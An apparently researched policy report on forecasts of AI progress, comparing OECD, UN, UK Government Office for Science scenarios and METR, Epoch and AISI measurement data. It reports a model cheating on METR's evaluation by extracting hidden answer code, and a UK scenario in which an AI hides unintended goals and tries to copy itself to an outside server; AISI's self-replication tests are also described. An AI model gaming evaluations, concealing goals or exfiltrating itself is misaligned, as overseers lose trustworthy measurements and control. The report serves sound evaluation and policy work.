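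The scenarios could include some probabilities despite the uncertainty. IPCC reports also deal with a lot of uncertainty, and they use "likely" to mean a chance of at least 66%. They don't assign probabilities to emissions scenarios, because emissions depend on what governments choose to do. AI progress also depends on choices about investment and regulation. But whether a training method will keep working is an empirical question, and experts can estimate the odds while admitting that they are unsure.

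The OECD paper gives some rough odds in words. Among the arguments against a stall, Hobbs and colleagues write that further improvements in algorithms are "likely" before 2030 and that continued scaling is likely to bring at least incremental gains. Together with the interviewees' expectations, these judgments put a complete stall well below even odds. They are much weaker evidence against acceleration, because only nine people were interviewed, and that was before the rapid gains of 2026.

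Bengio tells officials who want a firmer answer that a wise government or business prepares for all the plausible scenarios. He and his colleagues call the reason the "evidence dilemma": acting early risks locking in measures that don't work, while waiting for proof leaves society exposed.

An education ministry with one budget and a teacher-training plan that runs to 2035 can't both train teachers for classrooms where AI is an unreliable assistant and restructure the profession around AI that outperforms teachers. Advice to prepare for every scenario is therefore less useful to the ministry than it would be if precautions were cheap.

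The ministry can still use the scenarios by treating the lowest one as a minimum. AI systems are unlikely to lose the abilities they already have, so training teachers to work with today's systems makes sense in all four futures. The ministry could start that training now, delay commitments that would be hard to reverse, such as cutting the number of training places, and agree in advance what would make it reopen the plan. That might include independent evidence that AI can reliably finish month-long projects outside software. The ministry can do all this without a date for AGI, but it would still have no estimate of how likely it is to need the second half of the plan.

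### The UN panel's first report

A second international body, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has begun to report on the same subject. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. Its 40 members serve three-year terms and are independent of any government or company, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, and they plan a fuller report for 2027. The panel covers many more topics than the International AI Safety Report, including human rights, culture and child safety. Bengio's team limited the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report to risks at the frontier of AI, partly to avoid duplicating the panel's work.

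The panel is firmer about the pace of AI progress. Ressa told reporters that "the pace is not slowing" and that the members included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can accomplish has been doubling every few months, according to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*. It also expects AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, to "soon" complete work that takes human programmers days or weeks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*.

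In February, Bengio and colleagues expected AI to complete software tasks lasting several days by 2030, but only if the trend held. Five months later, a panel with a strict consensus rule wrote "soon" and extended the range to weeks. This is a noticeable shift in the direction company executives have been predicting. However, the panel's forecast is loosely worded, with no year or success rate in the press accounts, and Bengio's role in both bodies means it is not a fully independent check on the February forecast. None of these accounts mentions a date for AGI.

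The panel sent its report to all 193 UN member states before a conference on AI governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to The Standard, the report found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable new models. Many of these governments therefore have little means of checking the companies' claims or the panel's.

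## The UK Government Office for Science scenarios for 2030

Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has written two sets of five scenarios for 2030. They vary what AI can do, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate, while the OECD's four scenarios describe only what AI can do. GO-Science prepared the first set quickly in 2023 to inform the summit at Bletchley Park, but did not publish it until April 2025. It published the second on 15 June 2026.

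Neither set of scenarios gives a date for AGI, but together they show what the government's scientific advisers consider plausible by 2030 and how much their view changed in under three years.

### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

According to GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the office started its first set of scenarios with 27 questions about AI that seemed important and hard to answer, such as whether systems would improve themselves and whether developers would have enough chips. The team grouped these into five "critical uncertainties": capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed through workshops and reviews.

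For each of the five uncertainties, the team wrote two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030, giving 32 possible futures. At the low end of capability, AI improves gradually, responds only when asked, and needs human oversight. The high end is "Initial AGI", which can act without human input, even in the physical world, improve itself, and set its own goals.

The team then used morphological analysis, comparing each outcome with every outcome of the other four uncertainties and discarding combinations that made no sense. Each of the 40 possible pairs occurs in eight of the 32 futures, so rejecting one pair rules out eight futures. Thirteen futures remained, and experts voted for the five they considered "sufficiently diverse and interesting".

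The experts were therefore not voting on which futures were likely. In the workshops they had said that high capability fitted best with weak safety, yet two of the winning scenarios score high on both capability and safety. They had also said that low capability fitted best with open access and weak safety, but the one low-capability scenario has tightly controlled access and good safety. An official can't count how many scenarios share a feature and conclude that the experts expected it.

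GO-Science also left out any action by the UK government, so that departments could test their own policies against each future. It left out largely benign futures for the same reason.

### The 2026 trajectories and scenarios

For the new edition, the Government Office for Science worked with the AI Security Institute and the technology department, and rewrote all the evidence. Thirteen government bodies, including the Department for Education, joined the workshops, and the outside reviewers included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. The team made job losses a separate, sixth uncertainty because AI can spread widely without replacing many workers. They updated the old scenarios through research, workshops and review, but do not report a new count of combinations or a new vote.

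Each scenario now has a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. The ends of the scale mark the limits of what the office finds plausible for 2030. Even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026.

The office groups the scenarios into three capability trajectories. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030, mostly those where a computer can check the result, such as programming and cybersecurity. AI writes nearly all code and finishes jobs that would take an experienced person days. It is still worse than skilled people at open-ended work, original ideas and negotiation, and people sometimes have to step in.

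In the two scenarios where progress continues at its current rate, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks and outperforms them in certain domains. It can do most of what a remote worker does, including projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer, though people usually set the direction. It reaches this level in 2029 in one scenario and by 2030 in the other.

If progress takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, and by a large margin at some. AI systems take over the work of improving AI, which speeds up progress further. They learn continuously, rarely make errors and can pursue a goal over any length of time.

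The table gives the scores. A high score means more open access, safer systems, wider use, heavier job losses or closer cooperation.

| Scenario | Trajectory | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slows | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
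| Transformation Economy | Continues | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Takes off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(An annex lists Slow Burn's access score as 2, but the scenario itself has 3.)

Slow Burn and Open Frontier start from the same level of AI capability. In Slow Burn, organisations give AI little autonomy, and job losses fall mainly on junior staff. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download are nearly as good as the companies' best models. Businesses everywhere benefit, but so do criminals and hostile states, who can automate cyberattacks that last for weeks.

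The contrast is sharper on the middle trajectory. In Augmented Growth, the law, social attitudes and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Unemployment is stable, and real wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s. In Transformation Economy, equally capable systems push unemployment to recession levels, only half the people they replace find new work, and most of the profits go abroad. For an education or finance ministry, this difference matters at least as much as the year the systems arrive.

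Take-Off has no such counterpart. It combines the highest capability with the lowest security. The leading system has acquired goals its developers never intended, hides them, and controls critical systems. A ministry therefore can't learn from this set what very capable but well-behaved AI would mean for schools. The 2023 edition came closer with Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, which scored 5 for capability and 4 for safety, although its leading system may have been too general for anyone to test fully.

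### What the office says about AGI

The scenarios don't use the term AGI. In an annex, the Government Office for Science writes that AGI "may be developed significantly later than 2030" if it requires a major change of approach. Such a change could be needed if the transformer, the type of neural network behind current models, turns out to have fundamental limits. "Equally", the office continues, AGI could arrive before 2030 if developers can improve and scale up current techniques fast enough. The office uses "equally" to introduce the second possibility, not to say that the two outcomes are equally likely.

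The annex gives examples of developments that would make the earlier date more likely. Models might keep improving as they use more computing power on each answer. Developers might find good ways to score work that is hard to check, or the skills models learn from mathematics and code might carry over to such work. Officials can look for evidence of these developments. For example, an early date becomes more credible if models that excel at programming also become much better at designing experiments.

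The office advises against Fixating too much on the AGI threshold, but makes a firmer prediction that AI is likely to approach human-level performance in "certain key strategic domains" within the next few years, before it does so in others. A defence or cybersecurity official would need to act on that progress whether or not the same system could also do unrelated work, such as teaching.

The advice obscures how many of the scenarios include AGI. On the middle trajectory, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks, which meets the office's own definition of AGI. Three of the five scenarios therefore include AGI by 2030, and in two of those it arrives simply because current trends continue. Only Take-Off comes close to the stricter definition from Morris and colleagues, which covers any cognitive task.

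An official could thus cite the British scenarios to describe AGI by 2030 as either an ordinary or an extreme outcome. The OECD paper adds to the confusion because Hobbs and colleagues imagine similar systems if progress continues, but score them below human level on every scale.

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The 2026 annex on changes pairs each new scenario with the most similar old one, except Augmented Growth, which replaces Unpredictable Advanced AI.

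| 2023 scenario | Capability | 2026 scenario | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | Slow Burn | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | Open Frontier | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | Transformation Economy | 3 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | Augmented Growth | 3 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | Take-Off | 5 |

The office changed its capability scale between the 2023 and 2026 scenarios, so the fall in the average score from 3.6 to 2.6 doesn't show that it became more cautious. In AI Disappoints, from 2023, the big laboratories of 2030 are only just moving beyond advanced generative AI, meaning systems that produce text and images. In Slow Burn, a 2026 scenario with the same score, AI outperforms expert programmers. The systems in the 2023 "Wild West" scenario, which score 3, are weaker than those that score 1 in the 2026 set.

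The annex explains the changes in scores but doesn't list which earlier expectations came true, though comparing the two editions gives a rough answer. In 2023 GO-Science noted that Auto-GPT, an early program for carrying out tasks without supervision, often got stuck in a loop of its own questions and answers, and asked whether truly autonomous agents would be available by 2030. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, such agents appear in the late 2020s, planning long tasks and learning to use new software as they go.

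By June 2026 the Government Office for Science had reported, based partly on METR's measurements, that agents were already doing long tasks with minimal human help. Many systems also had some memory of past conversations, which the models of 2023 lacked. But they still made errors and couldn't keep learning from experience once in use, so the 2023 description had only partly come true.

Some of the expectations about misuse and competition also proved correct. The "Unpredictable Advanced AI" scenario includes serious AI-based cyberattacks, and in 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported a Chinese espionage campaign in which AI did 80 to 90% of the work. In the "Wild West" scenario, authoritarian states release some of the most advanced models, and Chinese models that anyone can download have been close behind the leading models since January 2025.

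Other features of the 2023 scenarios had not appeared by 2026. In the scenario called Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source developers overtake the big companies, but in 2026 models that anyone could download still trailed the companies' best by about three months. AI had also not begun to improve itself without people. The office knew of at least one case in which AI had helped produce a moderate advance in AI research, but that is far from automating the whole process.

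The top of the scale also rose, from "Initial AGI" in the 2023 edition to AI that outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities in the 2026 edition. The 2023 edition mentioned superintelligence only as a "wildcard", an outcome that GO-Science considered possible but not likely by 2030, in which AI repeatedly improves itself until it exceeds all people at all tasks. Repeated self-improvement now drives one of the five main scenarios, Take-Off, although AI in that scenario does not reach superintelligence.

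By contrast, the expected pace of automation in physical work slowed. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, robots and driverless vehicles are disrupting jobs widely by 2030. In Transformation Economy, robots are still uncommon outside industrial settings, and large-scale automation of physical labour looks increasingly likely only by 2040.

The rise at the high end tells us more than the rise at the low end, which was necessary because AI had already passed it. The range of plausible outcomes should normally narrow as 2030 gets closer. Yet the office now finds a more extreme outcome plausible with less than four years to go than it did with about six. This is evidence that informed opinion in government has shifted towards the executives' view, though it doesn't show how likely the office thinks that outcome is.

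### Scenarios without probabilities

The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios, arguing that officials face "deep uncertainty", in which nobody knows even the full range of outcomes, and that "calculating probabilities" cannot resolve this. It also says the future will mix elements of several scenarios and may move from one to another.

There is a good case for not assigning probabilities to whole scenarios, because each one combines six outcomes. Suppose rapid AI progress is certain, and each of the other five outcomes in the Take-Off scenario independently has an even chance. The full scenario would then have a probability of 1 in 32, or about 3%. A minister might see that figure and dismiss rapid progress as a remote possibility, even though it was certain in this example. A number from a workshop could also look more reliable than it is once it is copied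 into a briefing.

The scenarios also leave out government action, although GO-Science wrote in 2023 that it was "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030. The office therefore doesn't expect any of the scenarios to occur exactly as described, so asking how likely each one is would make little sense.

These arguments are much weaker for the three capability trajectories. AI progress to 2030 can't both slow down and take off, and the three trajectories cover nearly every possibility. British policy has little effect on how fast American and Chinese companies improve their models. The office could have asked its experts for rough odds on the trajectories and left the five scenarios without any. Officials would then have known how uncertain the experts were, even though the uncertainty would remain.

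Without such odds, readers are likely to supply their own, as with the OECD's scenarios. Treating the five scenarios as equally likely gives a slowdown 40%, continued progress 40% and a take-off 20%, while treating the three trajectories as equally likely gives each 33%. These figures reflect only how the office grouped its scenarios. Adding a second, safer take-off scenario would have raised the chance of a take-off under the first method from 20% to 33% with no new evidence about AI.

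The office doesn't treat all its scenarios as equally likely, though readers have to find the hints for themselves. It expects a few companies to keep dominating frontier AI towards 2030, which counts against Open Frontier, where many companies and countries compete. It also calls the level of adoption in Slow Burn the lowest plausible. Departments choose which scenarios to use. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed that AI would be highly capable and used only the three faster scenarios.

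Vivid detail can also mislead readers, because each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to happen in full. Take-Off, for example, includes a leaked memo suggesting that the system tried to copy itself to an outside server. When researchers showed the 2023 scenarios to members of the public, participants found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities. Officials may well react the same way.

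A ministry can still use the scenarios if it works out how likely a future would have to be for a precaution to pay off. Suppose the education ministry could spend £5 million now on a plan for retraining teachers, which would save £50 million if AI took off and nothing otherwise. The plan is worth the money if the chance of a take-off is above 10%. The Take-Off scenario describes what schools would have to cope with, so it can help the ministry estimate the £50 million saving, but it can't help the ministry judge whether the chance of a take-off is above 10%.

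The ministry needs a forecast for that, and forecasters disagree. In the pilot survey that Bengio and colleagues cite, specialists put the chance of a sharp acceleration at 20%, which would justify the plan, but superforecasters put it at 8%, which would not.

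## METR and Epoch AI trend data in government documents

The scenarios don't include a forecast, but measured trends seem to provide the data for making one. The best known are METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's data on benchmark scores and computing power. Officials often see these trends reduced to a single phrase, such as "doubling every seven months", and need to know the method behind it to judge how much weight to give it.

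### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete self-contained tasks that a computer can score, and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If nobody succeeded or nobody tried, a researcher estimates the length. According to METR (2026), the task set it adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks, which range from about a second to more than 20 hours.

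An AI model then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, with tools for writing and running code. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, relating the chance of success to the logarithm of task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure.

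The formula, which METR (2026) set out in a March note on its modelling assumptions, comes to this:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

METR puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 12 hours and its 80% horizon at about 70 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 0.6. On that curve, the model succeeds at 93% of tasks that take a person ten minutes but only 82% of those that take an hour, despite its 12-hour horizon.

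The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, and models usually finish much faster, so it doesn't show how long AI can work alone. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and a model's chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

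### The readings, and where they stop being reliable

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
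| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 7 hours 11 minutes on unpublished tasks alone |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours, if cheating counts as failure |

(The first four rows are January 2026 figures. In March METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.)

The estimated doubling time depends on the period and the tasks used. METR found 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. The older set of 170 tasks had given 165 days for models since 2023, so swapping and adding tasks made measured progress faster with no change in the models.

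By early 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. Only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. In May it warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's evaluation, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) put the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are discarded, and over 270 hours if they count as success. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement, but an official could have quoted any of them.

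On 20 November 2026, METR published new results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

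### From 12 hours to a working month

Getting from 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings. The table counts forward from February 2026 at three doubling times. The last two columns start instead from Opus 4.6's result on unpublished tasks and its 80% horizon of 70 minutes, respectively.

| Doubling time | A month at 50%, from 12 hours | A month at 50%, from 7 hours 11 minutes | A month at 80%, from 70 minutes |
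|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2028 | April 2030 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | August 2027 | July 2028 |
| 89 days | January 2027 | March 2027 | November 2027 |

The choice of doubling time moves the first date by about 15 months. The starting point matters less, because an error of a factor of two in the starting horizon shifts the date by only one doubling time. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds more than three doublings, which is almost two years at the slowest pace. An 80% success rate would still be poor for an employee whose projects each take a month.

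Kwa and colleagues' original trend reached a time horizon of one working month in 2030. Extrapolating from the 2026 measurement with the same seven-month doubling time moves that date to 2028, because horizons were by then well above the original trend. An official who used the original date should revise it, but cannot tell from the chart whether the faster pace will last.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

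METR's chart covers a narrow set of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader, combining scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. Developers rarely run every model on every benchmark, and old benchmarks are too easy for new models, so a plain average would not work. Epoch instead estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together, using an S-shaped curve much like METR's. It can compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark by linking them through other models with overlapping benchmarks.

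The index is useful for spotting changes in the pace of progress, but its units are arbitrary. A ten-point increase does not correspond to any number of hours or jobs, and no score marks the arrival of AGI.

METR used a benchmark index of this kind in a study of Anthropic published on 5 November. The blogger thezvi identifies the index as the ECI in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called that share very uncertain.

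The estimate included models that Anthropic had not released, so officials who follow only public models may notice an acceleration late. But METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. These limits make the estimate a weak basis for a precise multiplier, though it is still a good reason to take acceleration seriously.

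### Two doubling times in one British document

The UK scenarios of June 2026 give two growth rates for the length of tasks AI can complete. The introduction describes a rise from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which implies a doubling about every three months. In Annex B, the Government Office for Science writes that AI's ability to complete long, complex tasks "is doubling approximately every 7 months across many domains".

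The two figures can't both be right for the same two years. At seven months per doubling, a four-minute horizon in March 2024 would have grown to about 39 minutes by February 2026.

Dates mostly explain the difference. The annex relies on two METR publications from 2025, whose seven-month figure comes from a trend starting in 2019. That figure was a fair summary of the long-run trend but out of date for the present, and METR had published the 89-day figure more than four months before the scenarios came out. The introduction, by contrast, starts its count too late. GPT-4 had already reached a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023, so starting a year later leaves out a year in which the horizon barely changed. Counting from GPT-4 gives a doubling time of about four and a half months.

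"Across many domains" is also an overstatement. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), one of the annex's two sources, gives the seven-month doubling time for METR's own software and research tasks. METR also found exponential growth in other fields, but from very different levels.

The scenarios depend less on these numbers than they may appear to. If progress continues at its current rate, the office expects AI to complete tasks of "a month or longer" by 2030. Extending the 12-hour horizon at seven months per doubling gives about seven and a half working months by January 2030, while three months per doubling gives more than 200 working years, which has no clear meaning. The office says its scenarios draw on several kinds of evidence rather than simply extrapolating from one benchmark, and its cautious middle scenario supports this.

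The document also uses Epoch's data on computing power, and two of the figures need correcting. The office states that the computing power used to train AI models has grown "by more than 400% each year" since 2010. It cites an Epoch article whose title gives a doubling time of roughly six months. Doubling twice a year is fourfold growth, an increase of 300%. The office probably confused growing *to* four times with growing *by* four times. The error compounds, so that after four years, fourfold annual growth gives a factor of 256, while an annual increase of 400% gives 625.

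Second, the office reports that the performance of leading clusters of graphics processors doubles every ten months, and that "in line with this trend" they could be up to 20 times as powerful by 2028. At that rate, performance would double three times between June 2026 and the end of 2028, making the clusters eight times as powerful. A 20-fold increase would take until about the start of 2030.

These errors matter because whether the horizon trend is likely to continue depends partly on computing power. The office notes that much of the growth in horizons may come from equally rapid growth in computing power, and that progress could slow if computing power grows more slowly. An official who overstates hardware growth may therefore also overstate future progress.

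### What official summaries leave out

Other official bodies use the same kind of data, with different amounts of detail attached.

| Document | Figure | Success rate given | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, introduction | 4 minutes to 12 hours | About 50% | Software engineering |
| Government Office for Science, Annex B | Doubling every 7 months | None | "Many domains" |
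| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Half an hour | 80% | Software |
| OECD scenarios | 2 hours, doubling every 7 months | 50% | Software |
| UN panel, in press accounts | Doubling every few months | None | Tasks in general |

The British figure of 12 hours is 24 times the safety report's half an hour, though both documents describe early 2026. Most of the gap arises because the British figure is for a 50% success rate and the safety report's is for 80%. Opus 4.6's horizon is about ten times as long at 50% as at 80%, and the remaining factor of about 2.3 is consistent with the safety report's earlier cut-off. A minister who saw both figures without their success rates would reasonably conclude that the experts disagreed.

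Even researchers omit the success rate when they describe time horizons. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, which republishes the data, loosely defines the horizon as the longest task that the model "can complete". But Opus 4.6 can complete some tasks longer than 12 hours and fails some that take ten minutes.

The British introduction includes the success rate and a warning that the result doesn't imply equal autonomy in other fields. A later chapter adds that METR's data do not directly measure "broader, messier forms of cognitive work". The sentence in Annex B includes none of this. Neither passage has error bars, although METR (2026), a January essay by one of the method's main authors, puts the usual range at a factor of about two in each direction, and wider for the newest models. A careful briefing would have given the February 2026 horizon no more precisely than "roughly 6 to 24 hours".

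### The main criticisms and METR's replies

Critics object most often that the tasks are too tidy. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls them "contrived, unrealistic" and argues that the chart makes a story many people already believe look rigorous. METR largely accepts the first point. It found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their results fall substantially when a person, rather than an automatic test, judges the whole piece of work. It also describes its human completion times as those of a new hire or contractor who doesn't know the project. An experienced employee would often be faster, so the same AI would have a shorter horizon if measured against that person's times.

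In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that OpenAI's and Google's records of real work show far shorter horizons than METR's chart implies. He writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the chart's trend would predict. This is the most serious challenge to using the trend for forecasts, because it concerns the growth rate as well as the level. However, the data cover only a few months, and staff may give AI harder work as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. The data also come from the companies' own records, the kind of evidence that officials were hoping to check.

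A second dispute is about the people whose times set the scale. Transformer objects that METR used a very small, biased sample drawn from its own peers. In its March note, METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Correcting for this noise might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%. METR replies in its January essay that the long-run slope should hold despite such errors because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length.

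*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, mostly supports METR's trend. It carried the uncertainty in human completion times through to the results, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The time horizons were much less certain. A consistent error in human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts made them 28% to 47% longer. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

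A statistical critique from October is directly relevant to the British figures. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

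The British rise from four minutes to 12 hours includes that easy stretch, which accounts for nearly three of its 7.5 doublings. If those three had taken no time, the remaining 4.6 would have taken about five months each. Five months is therefore the upper limit on their average doubling time, and it is still shorter than seven months. But the three-month pace partly reflects where the rise began, so officials should be wary of extrapolating from it.

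### Why a longer task is not a date for AGI

Anyone who uses the trend to predict when AGI will arrive has to choose a task length to represent AGI. A month is a popular choice because many professional projects take about that long. However, METR's tasks are self-contained, while most month-long projects involve colleagues, clients and changes of plan. METR noted in its January essay that none of its tasks at the time included repeated exchanges with a person. It is unclear, for example, whether AI with a three-year horizon could replace an employee entirely or would need the same feedback from a manager as the employee does.

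AGI also requires breadth. Horizons for using ordinary programs by viewing the screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because models perceived screens poorly. If both abilities improved at the same rate, screen work would trail software by 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which is three to four years at seven months per doubling or about two years at four months. Some abilities may catch up faster, but a software trend can't show which.

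The need for reliability also delays automation. The January essay notes that some work is worth automating only when AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and that METR would need about 300 varied tasks at each length to measure a 99% horizon. Doubling the horizon also does not double the work that AI takes over, because a model that fails half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to repair.

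The curve could also bend upwards. A system able to do anything a person can, over any period, would have an infinite horizon. Steady doubling would never reach AGI in that sense, so growth would have to speed up at some point. The AI Futures model, which forecasts the arrival of an automated coder, has a setting for how quickly each new doubling gets easier. According to METR's essay, changing that setting alone moves the forecast between 2028 and 2050. Forecasters have little data to set it with, so they rely largely on judgment.

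In METR's November tests, researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Research and teaching both involve choosing what to test and recognising a good argument, and a computer cannot easily mark either. Officials, including those in education ministries, should therefore care more about a clear improvement on tasks like these than about the coding horizon doubling from one month to two.

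## The UK AI Security Institute's tests and other safety institutes

Most public comparisons of AI models use benchmarks that developers know, and developers can choose which scores to advertise. A safety institute can avoid these problems by writing its own tasks, keeping them private and running them itself, sometimes before a model's release.

In April 2026 CAISI, the American institute, tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but on CAISI's benchmarks it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. It almost matched Claude Opus 4.6 on a well-known set of science questions (90% against 91%), but scored 44% against 60% on a private test of rewriting programs in another language. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not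 drop the ones V4 Pro did well on.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has tested frontier models since November 2023. For two years it shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It published its first public overview in December 2025 to "cut through hype and misinformation", in the words of the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

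### Two years of British test results

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 systems. The institute's tests cover cyber security, chemistry and biology, autonomous work, skills that could help a model escape human control, companies' safeguards against misuse, and effects on society.

| Ability | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40% |
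| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% success, late 2023 | 50% |
| Expert-level cyber tasks | No success | First success by any model |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below PhD holders, 2022 | 60% above PhD holders |
| Simplified versions of steps a model would need to copy itself to other computers | Under 5% success, early 2023 | Over 60% |

PhD holders scored 38% on the biology questions, so a model that does 60% better scores only about 61%. Models still struggled to design a plasmid (a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish and rarely got beyond the early stages of a simulated cyberattack.

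AISI calls it "plausible" that the trend may lead "in the coming years" to capabilities widely acknowledged as AGI, or to otherwise transformative AI. Its glossary defines AGI much as the Government Office for Science does. But AISI gives no probability or number of years, and its statement could prove true without AGI if AI transformed the economy in some other way. AISI also tells readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

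The results do not name models or companies, which limits their use for checking a particular executive's claim. An official can learn that the best system of 2025 completed 40% of hour-long software tasks, but not which company made it.

### The length of cyber tasks

AISI's most detailed public trend tracks the length of the cyber tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long human experts need for them. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the method, which follows METR's time horizon and uses a success rate of 80%. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

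Each model can use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes) per task. This limit makes results comparable over time but understates what models can do, especially recent ones, which benefit most from a higher limit.

AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Part of the difference may come from the choice of period, as it does with METR's figures. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* traces the eight-month trend back to early 2023, while the February estimate starts in late 2024, when companies began releasing models that reason step by step before they answer. AISI had also described eight months as an upper bound, but the report's summary leaves this out. The summary also says that "performance" is doubling, when only the length of the tasks is.

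The February estimate does not depend on any one model, since leaving out any one of them gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results, which suggests that the pace is not specific to AISI's own tests.

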